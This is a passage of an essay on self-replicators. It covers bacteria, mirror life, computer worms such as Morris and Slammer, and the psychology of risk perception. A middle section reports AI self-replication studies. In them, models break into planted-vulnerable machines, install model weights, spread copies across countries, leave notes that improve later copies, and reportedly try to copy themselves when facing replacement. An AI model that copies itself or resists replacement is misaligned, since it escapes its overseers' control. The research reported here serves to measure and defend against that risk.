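Viruses and predators kill many of the bacteria that do find food. By common estimates, viruses kill 20 to 40 per cent of the bacteria in surface seawater every day, and single-celled predators eat a comparable share. An infected cell bursts and releases dozens of new viruses, which reach their next hosts sooner when the hosts are close together. A strain that multiplies unusually fast is therefore especially vulnerable to viruses.

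Bacterial division and death roughly balance. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon. If that total is steady, on average one of the two cells from each division dies without dividing again. Many bacteria hardly divide at all. Deep underground, where food is scarce, a cell may take years or centuries to double.

### Whether evolution would have made grey goo already

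Some sceptics argue that the history of life rules out a replicator that could consume the biosphere, because natural selection would have produced one by now if it were possible.

In 1998 the microbiologist William Whitman and two colleagues estimated that bacteria and similar microbes produce about 1.7×10³⁰ new cells a year. At that rate, they take about 400 years to produce 7×10³² cells, which is the number of replicators Freitas's biosphere-eating scenario would require. Over three billion years the total is around 5×10³⁹ cells, and each new cell was a chance for a mutation that natural selection could act on.

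This is good evidence that no small change to a bacterium makes it able to eat everything. A plausible reason is that digesting wood, skin and leaves takes different enzymes, and a cell that carried all of them would grow more slowly than a specialist. Even very destructive organisms tend to be selective. The fungus that causes chestnut blight killed about four billion American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century, but it did not do the same to oaks.

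The argument is much weaker for machines, because evolution has tried only some chemistries. It works mainly with proteins made from about 20 amino acids, and it changes them in small steps, each of which must produce a living organism. No animal has evolved a steel jaw or a radio, though both would be useful. Engineers can make a design that works only when it is complete.

Drexler suggested in 1986 that "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the energy in sunlight, while a good solar panel turns more than 20 per cent into electricity. But a panel cannot copy itself, and making one requires a long supply chain. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in about two days in good conditions. A self-replicating solar collector would have to outgrow duckweed, and its advantage in collecting light might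 not be enough.

So the objection should make us more sceptical of replicators that resemble life and compete with it for the same food. Evolution's failure to produce machines that use very different chemistry is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

### The replicators that changed the air

Another problem with the objection is that replicators have transformed the planet before. Cyanobacteria, bacteria that live by photosynthesis, evolved a way to take hydrogen from water and released oxygen as waste. The atmosphere contained almost no free oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago, when it began to build up.

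Oxygen was poisonous to many organisms then alive, and it probably killed them or drove them into mud and other places it did not reach. It may also have destroyed much of the methane that was keeping the planet warm, which would help explain a severe ice age around that time. The fossil record is too poor to show how many species died out.

The cyanobacteria did this through their waste, not by eating their competitors, and their feedstock was very common. A replicator that never touched living matter could likewise be catastrophic if its by-products were harmful, as Freitas's airborne machines would be if they blocked the Sun.

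But oxygen took many millions of years to build up. Photosynthesis today fixes about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year, not counting what plants and algae use themselves, according to a 1998 estimate by the ecologist Christopher Field and colleagues. That releases some 280 billion tonnes of oxygen. If nothing used the gas up, photosynthesis could produce the roughly 1.2 million billion tonnes now in the air in a little over 4,000 years. Animals, microbes and decay use nearly all of it, though, and on the early Earth iron and volcanic gases absorbed oxygen as well. The slow rise gave life time to adapt, and some organisms evolved to use the new gas.

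Cyanobacteria show that replicators can change a whole planet without any aim, but they are poor evidence that a replicator could do so in weeks.

### Mirror bacteria

A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things on Earth build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could hardly have produced one, because natural selection would have to reverse the molecules gradually, and a single reversed part would not fit the rest of the cell.

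In December 2024, when nobody had made a mirror cell, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included specialists in immunity, ecology and synthetic biology. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making a mirror cell and then stopped.

The scientists argued mainly that immune systems would fail to kill mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes. The body also usually has to cut up a protein before it can make good antibodies against it, and its enzymes would have trouble cutting mirror proteins. The scientists compared this with inherited immune disorders, in which the loss of even one defence can make ordinary infections deadly. They thought many animals and plants might be vulnerable too.

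The same mismatch would protect mirror bacteria outdoors. A virus copies itself with its host's machinery, which it couldn't do in a mirror cell. Predators might swallow mirror bacteria but get little nourishment from them.

A mirror bacterium could spread without growing unusually fast. A population that doubles each day and then loses half its members stays the same size. If the daily loss falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the population grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each day, and after a month it is about 240 times as large.

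A mirror bacterium could lose that advantage because it would have trouble using the many natural nutrients that have a handedness. If this limited the population to 1.6-fold growth each day before losses, the population would change by a factor of 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 a day and slowly die out. The scientists argued that nutrients without handedness are common enough for mirror bacteria to survive in many places. This is probably the most important uncertainty in their case, and it is hard to settle by experiment because the most direct test would require a mirror bacterium.

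Critics mostly questioned the urgency. The scientists themselves thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major advances. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared restrictions now to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Some chemists also worried about losing useful research on mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

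The second worry has a fairly good answer, because mirror molecules cannot copy themselves and the 2024 article supported continued work on them. It opposed only attempts to create mirror bacteria, and funding for those attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. The comparison with the transistor isn't very convincing either. People could respond to cybercrime as it appeared, whereas a mirror bacterium that had spread through soil and sea might be impossible to remove. Some drugs would still work against it in patients, but it would be impossible to treat every forest with them.

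Institutions responded quite quickly. Scientists and policymakers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation has no legal force, but a moratorium is easier to agree on before anyone has products that depend on mirror cells.

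### Which limits would apply to a machine

Bacteria show that replicators can exist in the wild, but not that engineers could build one from different materials. Food shortages, the build-up of waste and the time needed to spread limit bacteria and would slow any replicator. Viruses, predators and immune systems also limit bacteria, but they evolved alongside the organisms they attack. A machine made of unfamiliar materials might escape them, as mirror bacteria might, so the fact that bacteria stay in check is little reason to expect that the machine would.

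However, the more a replicator's chemistry differs from that of living things, the less it can feed on them directly. A mirror bacterium couldn't use most of the sugar in a leaf, and a machine built of metal and silicon would find little of either there. Grey goo would have to be able to consume nearly everything while being too chemically unfamiliar for anything to eat. Whether any design meets both conditions cannot be determined by analogy.

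The modest record of laboratory robots can't settle how dangerous self-replicating machines could be, because research has barely begun on the difficult part of the problem, which is making parts from raw material. A robot that made one copy of itself from sand and scrap metal would be much more worrying than one that made a thousand copies from ready-made motorised cubes.

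## Computer worms and AI models that copy themselves

Software has escaped and multiplied many times, though no robot ever has. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. In a 1982 article, John Shoch and Jon Hupp described worms they had written at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to do useful work on computers that were idle at night. They once left a small worm running overnight and found about 100 crashed machines in the morning. A copy of the program had apparently become corrupted, so each computer that loaded it crashed and the worm moved on to the next. Shoch and Hupp stopped it with an emergency signal they had built in.

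### The Morris worm

The best-known worm had no such signal. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it onto the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to show how poor network security was, and he meant the worm to use so little computer time that nobody would notice it.

Running many copies of the worm would slow a computer down, so Morris made the worm check whether a copy was already running on each computer it reached. If the answer was "yes", it normally didn't add another. But Morris expected administrators to protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

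That was far too often. Suppose every computer the worm can reach already has a copy. If each copy tries a other computers an hour, and p is the chance that it ignores a "yes", the number of copies N grows as

dN/dt = a · p · N,

with a doubling time of ln 2 / (a · p). Say that a is 10, which is an invented figure. With p = 1/7, the number of copies doubles every 29 minutes. The rule made growth seven times slower but did not stop it.

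Morris also relied on a second limit. Shutting down a computer killed the worm, and the court noted that computers were typically shut down every week or two. If each machine restarts every ten days, restarts remove one copy in 240 each hour. Restarts can keep up with new copies only if a · p is below 1/240, which means the worm must ignore a "yes" less than once in 2,400 times.

The worm's copies on each machine had to share the processor, and many machines became almost useless. A single wrong number in a sensible rule caused most of the trouble, which makes the worm a simple case of a misspecified objective. The worm also had ordinary bugs. Its code for signaling a computer at Berkeley after some infections, perhaps to track its spread, never worked.

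Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected, but the usual figure is 6,000. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there when people came up with that number, recalls that someone guessed the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. The astronomer Clifford Stoll surveyed the network and found that the worm had infected 2,000 computers within 15 hours. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

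When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley had worked out their own way to halt the spread within about 12 hours, partly because the overloaded computers were easy to notice. If Morris had chosen a better number, the worm might have kept spreading unnoticed for much longer.

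### Worms with better limits

Later worms caused trouble even when their built-in limits worked as written. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, which removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster used. Welchia deleted itself once the year reached 2004, but its search for new machines created so much traffic that it disrupted large networks, including one that served the US Navy and Marine Corps.

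Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iran's uranium centrifuges, had a limit similar to Ellery's generation counter. A USB stick that carried it could infect only three computers. But if each of those computers passed it to one new stick, ten rounds would still infect 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, computers. Stuxnet could also spread in other ways. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran. The worm had circulated for about a year before anyone identified it.

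Worms have spread at very different speeds, and Slammer multiplied far faster than any bacterium:

| Worm | Early doubling time | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | about 359,000 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 |
| Mirai, 2016 | 75 minutes | about 600,000 at its peak |

Slammer needed only 16 doublings to reach 75,000 machines, which would have taken a little over two minutes at its early rate. It took about ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic congested the network. Like other replicators, it slowed down as it ran short of resources, in this case bandwidth and new hosts.

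### Testing AI models one task at a time

An ordinary worm can do only what its programmer thought of, but an AI model that copied itself might work out how to get onto unfamiliar machines. It would have to copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training, along with the software that runs them.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the skills an AI model would need to copy itself. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four abilities: getting the model's weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and staying on those computers without people regaining control. It measures these abilities with 20 families of tasks in a closed environment with simulated banks and cloud companies.

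The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when tested on the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only about 7 per cent of attempts would score above 50 per cent if the attempts are independent. Models were good at renting computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to set up copies that would keep running and failed every identity check. Some also reported finishing tasks they had not started.

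AISI's *RepliBench* explains that its tests are better at ruling out replication than at showing it would succeed. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

Even the negative conclusion depends on how a model tries to copy itself, because two of the four abilities can matter much less. A model that breaks into other people's computers isn't buying anything, so it doesn't need to pass an identity check. It also doesn't have to steal its weights if they are already public, as those of "open-weight" models are.

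### Copies that made copies

A year later, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole process (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They told each model to break into a second computer and set up a working AI model there. The second computer had one easy, deliberately planted weakness and no defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

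| Model | What it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

The widely reported 81 per cent isn't a rate of self-replication, because Claude and GPT are closed models with no access to their own weights. They instead installed the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model. In von Neumann's terms, Claude acted as a constructor that followed another machine's description to build that machine, so the next generation would be Qwen and have Qwen's abilities.

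The open-weight models did replicate. In one test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each copy attacking the next machine. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in.

Each copy also received the original prompt, which contained its goal. The prompt was therefore part of the description that each parent passed to its offspring, so a mistake in it would have reached every descendant.

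In separate trials that used a different weakness at each step, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. This would slow a lineage but not necessarily end it, because a parent survives a failed attempt and can try again. At 6 per cent, it would need about 17 attempts on average for each success.

The models in these experiments were told to copy themselves, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a model would do so without being told. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a suitable network and were under pressure to keep a service running. They also cite earlier work in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced.

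Euronews (2026) pointed out that many computer viruses already copy themselves. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the new element was the speed of improvement. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded far more often, though the test was easy and a harder one might have shown less progress.

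Hardware would have severely limited these replicators. Each copy in the chain needed a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Such chips are expensive, and their owners would probably notice if someone else were using them.

### Running on television boxes

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, then examined whether a model could run on much more common hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, concluded that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices.

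In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

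The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day, so a job that required 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take three days. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to have a doubling time of days, compared with 75 minutes for Mirai. Mirai also ran on cheap devices, but it relied on methods its programmers had supplied. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI replicator could work out unfamiliar devices for itself.

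The replication test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with hundreds of billions of parameters, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

The researchers simplified the test in two important ways. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. As with Claude in the Palisade study, the model that did the copying could not have been the model it copied.

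Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate is that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their conclusion, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

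Nolan also reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This may prove more important than the forecast. A worm passes on only its code, but these models also passed on what they had learned, so a lineage could get better at spreading without any lucky mutation.

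### The critics and what came next

In *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*, Wright (2026) quotes Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's bug bounty programme, accusing Anthropic of "fear mongering driven marketing". Figueroa objected to the shortcuts. In one test, for example, the researchers had handled both the security barriers and the work of getting a model running. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", objecting that the researchers' own software launched the programs, which had explicit orders to spread.

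The critics are right that Anthropic did not show a small model replicating by itself, but Zhou and Freeman had already stated most of these limits. A company's motives also don't change its measurements. A better test of the criticism is whether the missing security step would have stopped the models.

The Palisade results suggest that breaking in isn't always the hardest part of self-replication. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. Another Qwen model gained control in 81 per cent and produced a copy in 13 per cent. But the weaknesses in Palisade's targets were also easy to exploit, so neither study shows how a small model would do against a device with a password and up-to-date software. Wright mentions an academic team that got an AI-powered worm to spread through a mixed network by using common weaknesses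 such as reused passwords.

In later work, Saxton tested one of the smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls his house lights. He gave it a list of three devices it could use, but it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One evening's test proves little, but a model this unreliable would probably struggle to install itself on a stranger's television. It might also fail to obey a limit on its own copying.

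*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) argues that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread secretly, because such models need so much storage and computing power. Its experiments therefore use small models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters that tries to reproduce by teaching a "child". The paper adds that better hardware and algorithms could make hidden copies easier to run. Many household devices already contain small AI chips.

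### Computing power and matter

All of these programs copy themselves onto computers that someone else built. In von Neumann's scheme, a worm is little more than the tape of instructions, and every computer it reaches already has the equipment to read and copy it. This is why the number of computers infected by Slammer could double in 8.5 seconds. A machine that had to make its own processor and power supply could not copy itself nearly that fast.

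A worm's carrying capacity is the number of computers it can use, and it cannot increase that number. An AI replicator that doubled every three days would take about two months to take over a million television boxes. In groups of 15, the boxes could run about 67,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model and together produce some 26,000 tokens a second. A rack of data-centre chips could probably match that. The boxes would therefore add little to the world's capacity to run AI models, though they might still do serious damage by flooding websites with traffic, as Mirai did.

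A slow replicator is easier to fight than a fast one, whether it consumes computing power or matter. If people clean up more than half of the infected devices in each doubling time, the population shrinks. They could conceivably do that in three days, but not in 8.5 seconds. Television boxes are hard to clean up because their owners may never know that anything is wrong, and many cheap ones never receive security updates. Anthropic advises people to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

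Defenders have an advantage against software that they would lack against grey goo, because the repair is also software. People can copy it to millions of machines almost as easily as the worm copied itself, while Freitas's clean-up fleet for airborne replicators would need factories to build it. Damage from software is also often easier to undo. Restarting an infected computer in 1988 removed the Morris worm, at least until another copy arrived, but nothing comparable would restore a forest that replicators had turned into machinery.

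The history of worms is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a physical replicator could do, but much better evidence about how people build and release replicators. Morris thought about how his limit might fail, and his remedy for one failure caused a worse one. He could not test the worm at full scale without releasing it, and the same would be true of a free-range replicator. People have also written and released many worms on purpose, which supports Freitas's worry about published blueprints. Fewer people could build a physical replicator, but one person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

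The difference between consuming computing power and consuming matter would narrow in an automated economy like Binder's. If AI systems ran the chip plants as well as the computers, a program that spread among them could order more hardware for itself, so the number of computers available to it would no longer be fixed.

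## Experiments on vividness and the judgement of risk

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested parts of the idea that people overrate vivid dangers and underrate inconspicuous ones, and the evidence for it is weaker than commonly thought. The idea is a common explanation of why people might neglect replicators. It implies that the public would demand protection against armed robots and ignore errors in a feedstock specification.

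People can overrate a danger by paying it too much attention, thinking it too probable, worrying about it too much or doing too much about it. These don't always occur together. A homeowner may think a fire very unlikely, hardly ever worry about one, and still pay for insurance every year. An experiment that changes one of these four responses is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Judging by what comes to mind

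The explanation usually starts from the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested it with questions that had right answers. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that first place was twice as common. Words like "kite" are easier to think of than words like "ask", and people seem to mistake that ease for frequency.

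In another experiment, people listened to recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and others had famous men and less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, which included about 12 of the famous ones and eight of the rest.

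Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people judge how likely a one-off event is by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it. They thought many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they had seen a film about one. This part of the theory matters most for grey goo, but Tversky and Kahneman supported it by appealing to readers' experience, not with an experiment.

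The same theory can also predict that people will neglect a risk. In an essay also called *Availability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that people treat events that have never happened as if they could not happen. In his main example, people turn down subsidised flood insurance when there has been no recent flood, and they seem to prepare for losses no greater than those from the worst flood they remember.

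A novel like *Prey* might make grey goo seem more likely, while the lack of any real replicator disaster might make it seem less likely. The theory doesn't specify which effect is stronger. The danger from armed robots is easier to call to mind, because news reports of drone attacks supply real examples.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments may be more relevant to replicators, though it did not involve danger. They gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. People probably did the first few multiplications and extrapolated, which produces far too low an estimate when growth keeps speeding up.

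People are prone to the same mistake with replicators. A gram of replicators that doubles daily reaches about a kilogram by day ten and about 1,000 tonnes by day 30. Someone who expected it to add a kilogram every ten days would predict three kilograms by then. They would underestimate the replicators even if they could see them clearly or had read a vivid description of them in a novel.

### Which deaths people misjudge

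The best-known evidence that people overrate dramatic dangers comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members they considered well informed. For each pair, people chose the cause that killed more Americans and estimated how many times more. Some of the answers were a long way out:

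| More common cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | League members who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| All disease | All accidents | 15.4 | 57% | 79% |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

These are some of the worst results. In most pairs where one cause was at least twice as common as the other, the majority chose correctly. People also tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, whether or not the causes were dramatic.

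Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate deaths from sensational causes and underestimate deaths from "quiet killers", and suggested that newspapers were partly responsible. The newspaper they examined reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide killed 23 per cent fewer people. Their conclusion about people's estimates became a textbook finding, but they had identified the pattern by looking at the results, without a statistical test.

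In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) searched 816 articles for attempts to repeat the original work and found two that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. He then analysed the original data and the two replications with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results.

There was very strong combined evidence that the media over-reported dramatic deaths, but not that people overrated them. The original American estimates were about eight times more likely if people overrate dramatic causes than if they don't. But the German and Swiss estimates were each more likely if people don't, as were all three sets combined, by a factor of about seven. Pachur also found other studies that had measured only people's estimates, and most of these showed no evidence of the bias either.

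The number of deaths of each kind that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. So people may well judge by what comes to mind but give little weight to examples they know only from the news.

This is a serious problem for the claim that vivid stories distort people's sense of probability, but it does not settle whether they do so for grey goo. Most people know somebody who has had a stroke or a car accident, whereas no one has been killed by a replicator. Without personal examples, people might fall back on fiction, or they might discount it as they seem to discount newspapers. Pachur also studied estimates of how often people die, and points out that how risky something feels may depend on other things.

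### Whether vivid descriptions persuade

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that people give too much weight to vivid information. Several experiments seemed to support this claim, and *Beyond the Obvious*, a paper on how people process vivid information, cites three of them.

One of the three, by Robert Reyes and colleagues in 1980, concerned a man accused of drunk driving. In the plain version of the evidence, he knocked a bowl to the floor at a party. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white shag carpet. The vivid details did not affect people's immediate judgements of his guilt, but two days later the judgements had shifted towards whichever side had the vivid evidence.

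Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found that most experiments showed no effect of vividness on judgement. Colourful language was generally no more persuasive than dull language, and pictures usually made little difference. The main exception was that a story about one person often outweighed statistics about many. But people may also find a story easier to understand, so its greater influence may not be due to vividness alone.

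Taylor and Thompson suggested that experiments might miss an effect of vividness because participants have to read all the material. Outside the laboratory, people may read a vivid report and skip the duller ones. If so, vividness affects attention more than it affects belief. A newspaper reader might click on a story about killer robots instead of one about feedstock limits, but find the two equally convincing after reading both.

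In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) note that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and that it sometimes strengthens a message and sometimes weakens it. They suggest that a vivid message makes people think of other things they know about the subject, which may support or undermine the message. For example, a graphic account of grey goo might seem more plausible to a reader it reminds of real pollution, and less plausible to one it reminds of a far-fetched film.

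The way a message is written usually has a fairly small effect on how persuasive it is. Across 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer might make, the average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, which is roughly the difference between persuading 45 people out of 100 and persuading 55. The option that works better on average often doesn't work better in a particular case.

### Invisible hazards that frighten people

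People fear some dangers they can't see, such as radiation. In a survey by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

To find out why, Slovic's group asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Many of these qualities rose and fell together, which allowed the researchers to place each hazard on a map with two main dimensions:

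- **Dread** is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, especially if some people bear the risk while others get the benefit.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood, slow to show their effects or impossible to observe.

In Slovic's 1987 account of this work, radioactive waste scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, while handguns scored fairly high on dread but low on unfamiliarity. Armed robots might start out unfamiliar and move towards the handguns as people got used to them. Grey goo would probably score close to radioactive waste. Invisibility counts towards unfamiliarity, so on this account it could make people more afraid of replicators.

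However, dread was a much better predictor than unfamiliarity of how risky people thought a hazard was. The hazards on the map also differ in many ways at once, so the map can't show that making a particular hazard invisible would frighten people more. And people must have heard of a hazard before they can dread it.

People can react very differently to two invisible hazards, as they have to radon and nuclear waste. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among people who smoke or used to. A test kit is cheap, but many householders have never used one. Nuclear waste from American power stations has killed few if any members of the public, yet plans to bury it have met fierce opposition for decades. When Slovic and two colleagues asked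 people what an underground nuclear waste repository brought to mind, the answers were mostly about danger, death and pollution.

Radon and nuclear waste are both radioactive and neither is visible, so the difference in how people judge their risks must come from something else. Radon is natural, nobody is to blame for it, and it is found in homes, where people feel safe. Nuclear waste is industrial, and somebody else decides where to put it.

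A dispute in New Jersey in 1986 comes close to isolating these differences. The state planned to move soil contaminated with radium, which gives off radon, to a quarry in Vernon Township, and thousands of people protested. Many houses in the same hills have high levels of natural radon, but there were no mass protests about that.

Public reaction to a replicator might depend on who had made it and whether people had agreed to the risk. One that escaped from a company's laboratory would resemble nuclear waste, a man-made risk that people had not agreed to. Slovic argued that people take even a small accident with a dreaded, unfamiliar technology as a sign of worse to come, so an escape that did little damage might still cause great alarm. Before any escape, people might give a flaw in a machine they found useful as little attention as they give radon.

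### Whether one worry crowds out another

Vivid dangers could also cause neglect indirectly, by using up people's capacity to worry. The psychologist Elke Weber calls this capacity the "finite pool of worry". Her evidence includes research with farmers in Argentina, who became less concerned about political uncertainty when a forecast made them more concerned about the climate, although the political situation had not changed. If the idea is right, films about killer robots might leave people with less capacity to worry about replicators.

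The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test. If people can only worry about so much, fear of the disease should have reduced their concern about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern had fallen. Respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found, however, that people posted less about climate change on Twitter when the pandemic was worse. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, then examined attention and worry separately, using social media and surveys from several countries. They found support for a finite pool of attention but not for a finite pool of worry. People may therefore talk less about a danger while remaining just as worried about it.

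Critics of warnings about extinction from AI often make a similar argument, that the warnings distract from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

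The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

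Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read, even vivid warnings about the end of humanity.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the distraction claim is untrue, which is broader than the study supports. Hoes and Gilardi showed that catastrophe headlines don't reduce readers' concern about other dangers. But a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while an editor who puts one story on the front page has to leave another off. The study did not measure what newspapers print or what governments fund, where the pandemic research suggests competition is more likely.

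### What moves people to act on AI risks

When people have to choose between messages, the results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about catastrophes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling from each.

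Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. One of their examples, swarms of tiny machines taking people apart molecule by molecule, is very close to grey goo. They accept that the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear war, but argue that many viewers still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

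All three reasons are plausible, but the survey can't show which is right, or whether different wording would have helped. A forced ranking always puts something last, so a low score doesn't mean a message has no effect. People also chose between messages in the survey, which did not record whether anyone later signed anything.

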